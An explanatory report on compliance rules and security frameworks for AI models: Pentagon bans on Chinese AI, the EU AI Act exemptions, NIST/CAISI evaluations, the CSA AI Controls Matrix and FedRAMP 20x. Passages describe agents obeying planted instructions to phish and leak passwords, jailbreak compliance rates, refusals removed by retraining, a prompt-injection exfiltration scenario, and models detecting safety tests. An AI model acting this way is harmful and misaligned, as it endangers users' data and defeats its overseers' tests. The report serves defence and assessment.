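Some rules apply to a model because of who developed it, regardless of the controls around it. Section 1532 of the 2026 defence authorization act bars the Pentagon from acquiring or using AI from companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or from those under foreign influence or control. It names DeepSeek and its backer, the investment firm High Flyer. WilmerHale notes that contractors may not use these tools either. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers case by case, for research and evaluation or for work such as counterterrorism. According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 6604 requires intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems.

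Amazon cannot make R1 acceptable under Section 1532 by hosting it in Virginia or adding controls. A mapping should record that the model fails the requirement, without listing the provider's safeguards as a partial match. Products built on Chinese models are harder to classify. A defence contractor whose programmers use Composer 2 would need to know that the product is built on a Moonshot model and whether the Pentagon treats it as Chinese AI.

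The House committees want to go further and bar Chinese models from all federal systems and contract work, with few waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. These are recommendations, so an American travel company can still use K3.1 Pro. The Commerce Department has put one Chinese developer, Zhipu, on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may supply to the company but does not forbid them to use its published weights.

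The EU's AI Act places fewer duties on developers of some open models, wherever the models come from. Developers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from both duties if the model's licence lets anyone use, change and share it, and if the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's design and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

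The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of data. For K3.1 Pro, the amount of data that would reach the threshold is:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Moonshot trained its much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens in 2025, so K3.1 Pro is probably above the threshold. Its licence could also matter, because under the European Commission's guidelines a licence is not open in the Act's sense if it requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. A model can therefore be listed as "open-weight" in a cloud catalogue and still get no exemption under the Act.

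These duties fall on the developer. A company that fine-tunes the model can become responsible for its own changes, but under the guidelines this generally happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The travel company's fine-tuning would use far less.

### How the US government tested Chinese models

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several of these models. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss) on 19 benchmarks.

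In some of the tests, the models worked as agents and encountered malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on American frontier models. In the simulation, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

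The NIST announcement is openly political and quotes the Commerce Secretary as calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", but the differences it reports are too large to dismiss for that reason. A better objection is that filters outside the weights may account for part of the American models' advantage, since three of the four are available only as services. A company that adds good filters to a DeepSeek model might narrow the gap, though the results don't show by how much.

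In April 2026 CAISI tested the capabilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ran the weights on rented cloud machines and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. The nine benchmarks it used covered five fields, and two of the benchmarks were not public. CAISI had committed to all nine before seeing the results.

CAISI combined the scores with a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance of success as:

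p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then put the abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months. A developer's own scores in a catalogue can mislead a buyer even if they are accurate, because the developer chose which ones to publish. V4 Pro was cheap for its ability, and cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them.

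CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% on a test of building working attacks, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. In a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone directed it and gave it initial access, according to TechInformed.

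The House committees report that in September an American developer found Zhipu's newest model comparable to an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The Zhipu model's refusals offer little protection once its weights are public. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog summary of the committees' findings, says that retraining cut the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400.

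Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried to limit K3.1 Pro's knowledge of hacking by removing related material from its training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%.

### Does American hosting remove the risk?

Critics and defenders of Chinese models are often talking about different products. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek's website and app a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", CyberScoop reported. DeepSeek runs that chatbot on servers in China. SiliconANGLE (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's R1 model can run on any server in the world, and The Stack called worries about sending data to China "moot" when an American cloud hosts the model.

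The defenders are largely right about the flow of data, because a model's weights are a file of numbers and cannot contact the developer. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Even the House committees accept that American hosting substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. An assessor can check whether a server can send data out by examining its network settings and trying to connect from it to an outside address.

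The model's behaviour, however, comes with the weights. When the chairmen announced their investigation in April 2026, they said that China's censorship regime had trained these models and that the models contained hidden vulnerabilities (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The best evidence for part of this comes from CrowdStrike, an American security company that tested the downloaded R1 weights in 2025. R1 normally wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of cases, but in 27% when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted the flaws, and thought they might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line.

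Defenders reply that users can change an open model. In February 2025, Perplexity released a version of R1 retrained to answer questions the original avoided. That May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the company did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app, but that it had modified R1 to remove harmful behaviour before offering it to customers. Such changes can fix known problems but are less reliable against a rare trigger that nobody has thought to test.

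A model's behaviour can also cause data to leak. Suppose the travel company lets its assistant read bookings and send emails. A prompt injection in a guest's message could make the assistant email the bookings to a stranger. This can happen with American models too, but CAISI's results suggest that it would be far more likely with an agent based on R1. The data could leak from a server in Virginia even if DeepSeek were not involved. To prevent this, the company could limit which addresses the assistant can email and require a person to approve unusual messages.

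The risk depends on the task. A model that only summarises complaints for staff can do less damage than one that writes software for a power station. In July, the chairmen called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

Tests before deployment may also miss problems because some models can recognise when they are being tested. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that Neo Research found this in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The travel company should therefore also check a sample of the assistant's real conversations and emails. It can do this whether it runs the model itself or uses a provider's service.

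## AI control matrices and overlays: mappings published with their gaps, July 2025 to 2026

The travel company needs several checks for its copy of K3.1 Pro, including signatures, safe file formats and a bill of materials. In July 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance published the AI Controls Matrix, which combines these checks with ordinary cloud security controls in one catalogue. Version 1.0 had 243 controls, and version 1.1, from mid-2026, has 247 in 18 domains.

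The Alliance also publishes mappings from the matrix to other frameworks. Adobe's 2020 table gave only clause numbers, but the Alliance adds a rating of whether the other framework covers each control in the matrix fully, partly or not at all.

### What the matrix contains

*AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the matrix as a superset of the Alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix. The AI matrix therefore includes many controls that have little to do with AI, such as background checks on new staff and rules against leaving confidential papers on desks. A provider that already follows the older matrix can keep its existing controls and add the new ones.

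The Alliance assigns controls to five roles:

- The model provider trains and distributes models.
- The cloud service provider supplies the infrastructure.
- The orchestrated service provider runs the platform that connects models to a business's systems.
- The application provider builds the product that people use.
- The AI customer uses the result.

The travel company installs K3.1 Pro on rented machines and builds an assistant on it, which makes the company an application provider and probably an orchestrated service provider too. The Alliance publishes separate auditing guidelines for each role, so the company's auditor would need two sets.

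The model security domain has 13 controls, which cover the training pipeline, scans of model files, documentation, resistance to attack, hashes and signatures, monitoring, failures, open models and safe file formats. The domain was already in version 1.0, although Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* lists it as new in version 1.1.

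MDS-08 requires a company to compare a model's hashes with the originals at least once a year or whenever the model changes hands. A company that did only this could run an altered file for almost a year. MDS-09 closes that gap by requiring the company to verify the model's signature each time it loads the model from storage.

Bregkou lists the protection of model weights among the topics the model security domain addresses, but none of the domain's 13 control texts mentions theft. A hash check detects changes to a file, so it wouldn't detect someone copying the weights. The closest advice on theft is for LOG-03, a security monitoring control in another domain. For that control, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to check whether the developer's monitoring would detect someone removing a model. A developer that wants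 to map its rule on copying weights to the matrix should therefore look beyond the model security domain.

### One control and how an auditor checks it

MDS-12, "Open Model Risk Assessment", applies to any cloud provider with open-weight models in its catalogue. The provider must have a process for evaluating the risks of open models, review those risks periodically, and monitor and reduce any vulnerabilities it finds. The control does not specify a method, a review interval or an acceptable level of risk.

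For a cloud provider, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* gives the auditor four steps:

1. Verify that the provider's infrastructure protects open-weight models from unauthorised access.
2. Review how the provider looks for security flaws when it adds such a model to its services.
3. Assess whether its security testing keeps watch for possible vulnerabilities.
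4. Confirm that its security requirements comply with government and industry rules.

Because anyone can download the files, step 1 seems to make more sense as protection against tampering with the provider's copy, or against access to a customer's fine-tuned version.

Step 4 of the guideline covers a whole mapping exercise in one sentence and doesn't specify which rules to check against. One auditor might check the provider's requirements against FedRAMP, while another might also include the EU's AI Act and the Pentagon's ban on Chinese models. Both could report that the provider passed step 4, and a customer would need to see their working papers to learn what each had compared.

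The guideline for model providers requires different evidence for the same control. The auditor looks for a catalogue of the weaknesses that come with public weights, measures such as disguising the weights, and advice to downstream users on running the model safely. Moonshot and a cloud provider that hosts K3.1 Pro could therefore both pass MDS-12 with entirely different evidence.

For some controls, the audit steps for cloud providers do not check the main requirement. MDS-02 requires scans of model files for vulnerabilities and attacks. The six steps for auditing a cloud provider cover access, logging, unauthorised changes, compliance with data security rules, transfer and backups, but none checks that anyone has scanned the files. MDS-10 requires continuous monitoring of a model's performance to catch sudden changes in its predictions. At a cloud provider, the auditor mainly examines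 how the infrastructure tracks resource use, such as how busy the chips are, which may not show whether the model's answers have got worse.

The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to use professional judgement and adapt the procedures, so a good auditor would probably ask to see the scans anyway. The guidelines also contain what look like copying errors. For example, the model provider's steps for MDS-13, on safe file formats, describe the duties of the orchestrated service provider. Software that turned the guidelines into a checklist might miss this error, which a human auditor would notice.

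Control STA-05 requires an organisation to record who is responsible for every control in the matrix. At a model provider, the auditor confirms that the provider has mapped all the controls to its internal framework and marked each as its own, inherited or the customer's. The auditor also checks the assumptions behind the mapping. For example, the model provider may have assumed that its cloud host monitors the model, while the host assumed that the provider does.

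### The gap table and its direction

Version 1.1 includes mappings to five frameworks or pairs of frameworks, including AIUC-1, a certification for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. The first three columns of numbers below are Bregkou's counts, and the last two show the total share of the 247 controls that each framework covers.

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap | Covered fully | Covered fully or partly |
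|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | 210 | 34 | 3 | 85% | 99% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 | 59% | 98% |
| AIUC-1 | 70 | 73 | 104 | 28% | 58% |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | 20% | 66% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1 | 18 | 119 | 110 | 7% | 55% |

A full gap means that the other framework has no counterpart to one of the matrix's controls. The EU AI Act, for example, has 85 full gaps. The table doesn't count the duties in the Act that the matrix doesn't cover, so it can't show whether a company that meets the matrix's controls also complies with the Act.

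Suppose a matrix has two controls, a law has ten duties, and each control exactly matches a different duty. The table would show no gap for either control, or 100% coverage, but a company that met both controls would still have eight duties left to meet. The real table would likewise look the same whether or not any control in the matrix addressed the Act's conformity assessment.

Bregkou advertises the matrix as having "pre-mapped alignment to every major AI security standard and regulation". A buyer could easily read this as a promise of compliance. Supporting that promise would require a list of the Act's duties that shows how much of each one the matrix covers.

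The table is more useful to a company that already follows one of the other frameworks and wants to adopt the matrix. A company that meets ISO/IEC 42001 could start with the five controls that the standard lacks, then work through the 97 it covers partly. It should still spot-check the 145 marked "no gap", because that label may mean only that the standard addresses the subject. ISO/IEC 42001 sets broad objectives, and Bregkou describes the matrix as a way to put them into practice. If that description is right, a company could meet the standard without operating the specific control.

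**Partial matches.** Coverage by the EU AI Act is 20% if only full matches count:

50 ÷ 247 ≈ 20%

Including partial matches more than triples it:

(50 + 112) ÷ 247 ≈ 66%

The way partial matches are counted also changes the ranking. AIUC-1 covers more of the matrix than the Act does if only full matches count, but less if partial matches count too. If each partial match counts as half, both cover 43%. No single figure is correct, because a partial match can mean that two texts differ in one detail or that they share only one. A percentage quoted from such a table should therefore come with an explanation of how partial matches were counted.

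Bregkou attributes the low scores to risk frameworks and laws intentionally leaving out infrastructure. NIST's AI framework leaves matters such as data centre security to companion documents such as SP 800-53, and the Act doesn't prescribe how to secure a building or an employee's laptop. This is a fair reason not to treat the 110 full gaps as a fault in NIST's work. The explanation is less complete for the Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the infrastructure that holds them but doesn't specify the controls.

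AIUC-1 also leaves general IT security to other standards, mainly ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. Bregkou attributes 97 of AIUC-1's 104 full gaps to this. Excluding those 97 controls, AIUC-1 fully covers 70 of the remaining 150, or 47%, and lacks seven. The seven include one specifically for prompt injection, one for safe file formats and one for a bill of materials for the service.

Bregkou also gives each framework a star rating, but the ratings are harder to defend than the counts. Bregkou rates AIUC-1 "High" even though it has full gaps in 42% of the controls, and the EU AI Act only "Moderate" with full gaps in 34%. Bregkou justifies AIUC-1's rating by its deliberate exclusions, but explains the gaps in the Act and the NIST frameworks in much the same way without raising their ratings.

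### How far to trust the ratings

The Alliance may have rated some standards more generously than others. The 97 controls that AIUC-1 leaves to other standards concern matters such as physical security, staff, employees' devices and business continuity. ISO/IEC 42001 has only five full gaps in the matrix, so the Alliance must have rated at least 92 of those 97 controls as at least partly covered by that standard. Perhaps the raters counted its broad clauses on risk and resources as partial coverage of nearly everything. If they had read the NIST frameworks as generously, those would probably have far fewer than 110 full gaps.

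AIC4's high score has a simpler explanation, which is that AIC4 is partly based on the Cloud Controls Matrix, through C5. The AI Controls Matrix is also based on the Cloud Controls Matrix, so a large overlap is expected.

Bregkou credits a working group and outside reviewers but does not describe how they rated the matches. Reviewers can catch errors, but a reviewer who sees an existing rating may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one on their own. A better test is to have two experts rate the same controls without seeing each other's answers. Very few such experiments on security frameworks appear to have been published, with either experts or language models, so there is no good figure for the accuracy of a typical mapping.

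Such an experiment would also have to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two raters know nothing about the texts, but each uses "no gap", "partial gap" and "full gap" as often as the Alliance did for the EU AI Act. The chance that they agree on a control is:

(50/247)² + (112/247)² + (85/247)² ≈ 0.37

For AIC4 the same calculation gives 0.74, because both raters would choose "no gap" most of the time. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, then:

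κ = (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two experts agreed on 80% of the controls, kappa would be about 0.69 for the EU AI Act but only 0.22 for AIC4. If a mapping's publisher reported only the 80%, readers therefore couldn't tell whether the experts had done much better than chance.

Language models could make these experiments quick to run, since a model can rate all 247 controls many times in an afternoon. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time. To check accuracy, researchers would need a set of matches that experts had first rated independently and then discussed until they agreed, and would have to keep it out of the models' training data. They would also have to report errors by type, because marking a missing duty as covered does more harm than flagging a correct match for review.

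### STAR for AI

In October 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance launched STAR for AI, an extension of its cloud assurance programme. Version 1.1 of the Alliance's AI controls matrix comes with 320 questions about how a company implements the controls. At Level 1, a company completes this questionnaire itself and publishes its answers in the Alliance's public registry.

The company can also submit the answers to Valid-AI-ted, a service that scores them with language models. A passing score earns a badge in the registry. According to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025), the Alliance first introduced the service for cloud self-assessments and described its reviews as fast and objective.

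The badge depends more on a company's answers than on its systems. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says it shows that a self-assessment meets benchmarks for completeness, clarity and the maturity of the company's governance. A provider that clearly described scans it never ran could presumably score as well as one that ran them. The service also suggests improvements, which a company can make by fixing a control or by writing a better answer. The Alliance's announcement doesn't report how often the scores agree with those of human auditors.

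Publishing the answers gives some protection against false ones, because customers, competitors and former employees can read them. It also saves buyers work, because they can compare two providers' answers to the same question instead of sending each a questionnaire.

Level 2 adds an outside audit. When it opened in November 2025, the only route was an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with a scored self-assessment, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA STAR for AI* still listed only that route in August 2026. By November 2026, the Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* listed four routes: ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, the two together, and SOC 2, each with a self-assessment that has passed Valid-AI-ted.

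A provider can therefore now get a Level 2 listing with a general security certificate and no AI management certificate. The routes may also differ in what the auditor tests. The registry describes the combined route as using both ISO standards "together with" the matrix, which suggests that the auditor examines the matrix's controls as well as the management systems. A buyer should ask which route a provider took and who checked its answers about, for example, model signing.

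Microsoft and Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, were the first two companies to reach Level 2. Microsoft's listing in the Cloud Security Alliance registry dates from 2020 and covers Microsoft 365, its office software, but not Azure. Microsoft published both its cloud and its AI questionnaires there as part of the certification. Anthropic, Zendesk and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, had posted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in the registry before Level 2 opened, but the certificates alone did not give them Level 2.

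Since June 2026, companies in the registry have also been able to display an AIUC-1 certification, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). A separate body issues it, and it doesn't change a company's STAR level. AIUC-1 would be most relevant to the travel company once its assistant could change bookings or send emails. The company would still need another audit for the data centre and staff accounts, which AIUC-1 doesn't cover.

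### NIST's overlays

NIST is adapting SP 800-53 for AI instead of writing a new catalogue. In August 2025 it published a concept paper for a series called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). Federal agencies and their suppliers already use SP 800-53, so they could apply an overlay without first mapping one catalogue to another.

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes overlays for five situations:

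- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chatbot
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents that work together
- developing AI models.

The overlay for developers would connect SP 800-53 to the development practices in SP 800-218A and to NIST's draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. Advice on protecting model weights during training would naturally belong in this overlay.

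In January 2026 NIST released an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, for discussion at a workshop. The outline describes a three-step method (NIST, 2026). NIST first matches each attack on its list of known attacks on AI, and the defences against it, to controls in SP 800-53. It then identifies the controls that an organisation should already have because they belong to the moderate baseline. Finally, it tailors the controls to the use case.

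One example in the outline is a system that reads job applicants' résumés and predicts who will succeed. An attacker might want to learn about people in its training data. The overlay would add SC-7(10), the control on preventing exfiltration, for the periods when the system is in use and under maintenance, with this guidance:

- Protect the model's algorithms, its data structures and its training data from leaking through ordinary use of the application.
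- Test whether an attacker could plant data in the model that helps to extract more of the training data.
- Decide how often to test according to the sensitivity of the data and the importance of the system.

NIST explains that an attacker who already knows more can extract more. To test the résumé system, someone could submit a résumé with half of a past applicant's details and see whether its responses help reveal the rest.

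This guidance would do little to help a developer stop someone from copying a weights file. The outline deals mainly with leaks through the application and assumes that exfiltration may matter less during training, when ordinary IT methods may prevent it. That assumption is reasonable for a résumé screener but not for a frontier model, whose weights are extremely valuable even before release. A mapping from a rule on copying weights to SC-7(10) would remain partial even with this overlay.

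The outline covers 11 sample controls. Six are outside the moderate baseline, so an agency would have to add them. For ten of the 11, NIST proposes changing only the discussion, which explains a control's requirement without adding to it. The overlay may therefore change less than readers expect for the five controls already in the baseline.

AC-6, the control on least privilege, for example, requires organisations to give people and programs only the access they need. The proposed discussion advises giving each training pipeline and monitoring agent its own identity, restricted to specific datasets. An organisation that let two pipelines share an account would be ignoring this advice, but an assessor might still find that it met the control, because the requirement itself hasn't changed.

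The exception is RA-5, on vulnerability scanning. NIST proposes to fill in the control's blank for how often to scan: when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets according to risk. An assessor can test the first two by comparing scan dates with the dates of model updates.

NIST wrote the overlays for organisations that already follow the moderate baseline, although it asked for comments on this assumption and plans to revisit it. A small company without that baseline would have to put it in place before an overlay was much use. The matrix includes ordinary cloud controls, so such a company could start with the matrix instead.

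NIST planned to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive AI overlay by the end of June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In early December 2026, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still offered only the concept paper and the January outline. The outline names nearly 50 more controls for possible inclusion but has no text for them. An agency that wants to secure a chatbot needs the generative AI overlay, which NIST has scheduled after the predictive one. Providers therefore cannot yet comply with these overlays, even if they advertise that they do.

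The Cyber AI Profile, a companion document that applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI, is also unfinished. *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (National Law Review, 2026) dates the preliminary draft to 16 December 2025. Its three areas are securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The profile describes outcomes, while the overlays are meant to specify controls, so an agency could use the profile to set priorities and an overlay to choose safeguards.

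According to NIST, participants at the January workshop discussed how to keep the profile stable and the need for consistent AI terms. NIST planned to use the discussion for its next draft.

### From "AI" to "SI"

The terms later became less consistent. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". On 20 October, NIST renamed COSAiS as Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, or COSIS. NIST did not change documents it had already issued, so the January outline still has the old name.

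NIST now calls a program that sorts résumés an "SI system". The five use cases are the same, and the new term does not imply a more capable system. Outside the US government, the EU's AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Controls Matrix still use "AI".

For mapping, the change mostly causes problems with searches. Someone who searches NIST's website for "SI" may miss SP 800-218A, and a tool that pairs requirements by their wording may fail to match a new American text with a European one on the same subject. Document and control numbers are safer, but software has to read them in full, because "SI" has long stood for the System and Information Integrity family of controls in SP 800-53. SI-10, for example, requires a system to check its inputs, whether or not it uses AI.

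## The US government replaces written descriptions with tested indicators: FedRAMP 20x, March 2025 to December 2026

While NIST worked on AI guidance for the controls in SP 800-53, FedRAMP changed how cloud providers prove they meet those controls. In March 2025 it announced FedRAMP 20x, a new route to certification. Under the older route, providers described in writing how they met each control. Those using 20x instead show evidence for a shorter list of security outcomes, and software produces as much of that evidence as possible.

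### The older route

FedRAMP calls the older route Rev5, after the fifth revision of SP 800-53. A provider normally needed a federal agency as its sponsor. The provider wrote a System Security Plan covering every control in the baseline, and an assessor compared the service with the plan. FedRAMP said it began the 2025 fiscal year "operating in crisis" (FedRAMP, 2025). Final decisions took more than a year, sometimes almost two, and only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years.

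Long plans contributed to the delays, but so did the nearly year-long shutdown of the Joint Authorization Board, a panel that approved services for the whole government. More reviewers might have shortened the queue without any change to the evidence. But Congress had called for automated security assessments, and in April 2025 FedRAMP argued that automatically producing and reviewing documents would not meet that requirement.

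FedRAMP promised to cut certification time from months to weeks, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP announces new approach to assessing security of cloud services providers*. FedRAMP also stopped giving new guidance on the Rev5 baselines after 31 March 2025 and ended its "triple check" reviews of Rev5 packages. Providers using Rev5 therefore lost some support more than a year before 20x opened to everyone.

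### Why FedRAMP removed its fixed values

FedRAMP used to fill in most of the blanks in SP 800-53's controls, such as how often a provider must perform a task. It took these values largely from older standards that the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security had agreed on before they used commercial clouds.

FedRAMP concluded that providers treated these minimums as maximums and that almost none tried to exceed them. If FedRAMP required an action at least every 30 days, providers wrote "every 30 days" in their plans, even if their commercial service did it daily. The plans therefore understated what some providers did and gave others no reason to do more.

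A provider has a good reason to write down the looser number. Suppose an automatic job runs every day but fails on 1% of days, independently of one another. The chance of a year without a missed day is:

0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.03

A provider that promises to run the job daily will almost certainly break that promise within a year, and an assessor may record a finding. If it runs the same job but promises to do so only every 30 days, it will practically never receive a finding.

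In June 2026 FedRAMP announced that it would remove the vast majority of its values. Providers now set their own, based on what they actually do, and record them for agencies to review. FedRAMP expects this to improve security and make documents more accurate. That may happen if agencies compare the values and prefer services with stricter ones. If they don't, a provider can still choose a loose value, such as 90 days, to avoid findings, and there is no longer a common minimum to prevent this.

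Agencies that relied on the common minimum now have more to read. If an agency uses 12 services and each provider fills in 100 blanks, the agency has 1,200 values to check, most of which it used to know in advance. Software can help if all providers record the values the same way. FedRAMP requires a simple machine-readable format, but leaves providers considerable freedom over the details.

The change also affects mappings. Before, a provider could mark its own 30-day rule as equal to FedRAMP's 30-day value. It can still mark the two as equal if it now fills in the blank with its own rule, but it is then only comparing that rule with itself.

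FedRAMP kept fixed deadlines for some tasks, including dealing with security flaws. For example, under FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026), a provider in the entry class should at least reduce the danger of the most serious flaws within four days if attackers can probably exploit them over the internet. FedRAMP reminds providers that these deadlines are maximums and that providers should act much faster. It had less success with similar limits in the past.

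### One indicator, from its text to its test

A Key Security Indicator is a short statement of a security outcome for which the provider must show evidence, using automated checks where possible. FedRAMP's April 2025 draft listed 48 indicators in nine groups over about five pages. FedRAMP designed them so that a check could often return true or false.

One indicator in that draft reads, "Enforce phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication (MFA)." In September 2025, FedRAMP's *RFC-0014 Phase Two Key Security Indicators* listed eight SP 800-53 items under the indicator's number, KSI-IAM-01. One of them, IA-2(1), covers privileged accounts and applies to a Perplexity engineer who can open stored conversations. The following table shows how much a check of the provider's login settings would reveal about each item.

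| SP 800-53 item | What it covers | What a check of login settings shows |
|---|---|---|
| IA-2(1) and IA-2(2) | Multi-factor login for privileged and ordinary accounts | Nearly everything |
| IA-2(8) | Logins that an attacker cannot record and replay | Most of it, because phishing-resistant methods normally prevent this |
| IA-2 | A unique identity for each user | Part: two people may share an account |
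| IA-5 | Issuing, protecting and replacing passwords, keys and the like | Part |
| IA-8 | Identifying outside users, such as customers | Part, if the check includes their accounts |
| AC-2 | Creating, reviewing and closing accounts | Little |
| SC-23 | Protecting a session after login | Nothing |

Like Adobe in 2020, FedRAMP published this mapping as a list of control numbers without stating the type of each relationship. AC-2, which appears under five indicators, requires among other things that account managers be notified when staff leave or transfer. A provider could pass the login check without ever notifying them, and readers can't tell from the list which of the five indicators, if any, would reveal that.

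The problem is greater for broader indicators. KSI-IAM-04, on giving people only the access they need, has 39 items in the list, including PS-3, which requires the provider to screen staff before giving them access. A program can confirm that an engineer's access expires after an hour, but not that anyone checked the engineer's background.

FedRAMP lets providers design their own checks. A program for KSI-IAM-01 could take four steps:

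1. Get the list of accounts from the system that manages logins.
2. Look up every login method that each account may use.
3. Return "false" if any account can log in with a method that phishing can defeat, such as a password and a code sent by text message.
4. Save the result with the date, the number of accounts and the names of any that failed.

Suppose the provider has 4,000 accounts, and eight still accept text-message codes. An assessor who examined 25 accounts at random would have about a 95% chance of missing all eight. The program can run every day and will find all eight if they are in the system it checks. But if they are emergency accounts that the provider keeps in a separate system, the program will miss them and return "true" every time.

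The assessor therefore has to examine the check as well as its result by reading the program, comparing its list of accounts with other records, and finding out which login methods it treats as safe. The assessor could also ask the provider to create a test account that accepts text-message codes, and if the program still returns "true", the program doesn't work. FedRAMP (2026) found that reviews went much faster when assessors had examined the programs' code and providers had clearly defined what counted as a failure.

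Some outcomes are hard to reduce to true or false. One indicator is whether a provider has enough security staff and money. For a Low authorization, FedRAMP accepted a written statement about general budget or staff numbers. For Moderate, it planned to require automated evidence that security staff took part in everyday operations. An automated check can count the software changes that security engineers reviewed, but a high count could mean that a small team approves everything without reading it.

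### What the pilots found

FedRAMP tested the indicators in two pilots. The first ran from April to September 2025 and led to authorizations at the Low level. In July, FedRAMP (2025) congratulated the first four companies: Flock Safety, Infusion Points, Meridian Knowledge Solutions and Vanta. According to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*, FedRAMP received 26 complete submissions and finished reviewing 13 during the pilot. It had not expected so many submissions, and a government shutdown that began on 1 October delayed the remaining reviews.

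The submissions ranged from "extremely high quality" to "terribly confusing". FedRAMP concluded that assessors would have to change their method entirely, because they were used to checking each control against a minimum. The largest group of products was compliance software. Its makers know the subject unusually well, so their success is weaker evidence that an ordinary software company could do the same.

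The second pilot ran from November 2025 to March 2026 at the Moderate level. It was open only to companies that had passed the first pilot, AI services with priority status, and certain tools for compliance and for sharing security documents. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions. It granted the first authorizations on 6 March and authorized six more providers by 27 April.

Assessors valued the cooperation but did not know how deeply they had to test or how much they had to cover. This was a serious problem in the Moderate pilot, which added few indicators. FedRAMP had explained that the existing ones already covered almost every Moderate control, so providers would instead have to show more depth and automation. The two levels therefore differed largely in the depth required, which assessors found unclear. One assessor might run a provider's login check once, another might plant a faulty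 account and search for missing accounts, and both could report that the provider had passed.

In its recap of the second pilot, FedRAMP calls for more guidance for assessors and praises 20x for freeing security teams from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance". The pilots show that companies can build these checks and FedRAMP can review them. But neither recap compares the findings with those of a Rev5 assessment of the same service, so there is little basis yet for judging which method finds more faults.

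### The 2026 rules

FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on 24 June. The rules cover both routes and apply until the end of 2028. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that 20x was no longer just a pilot.

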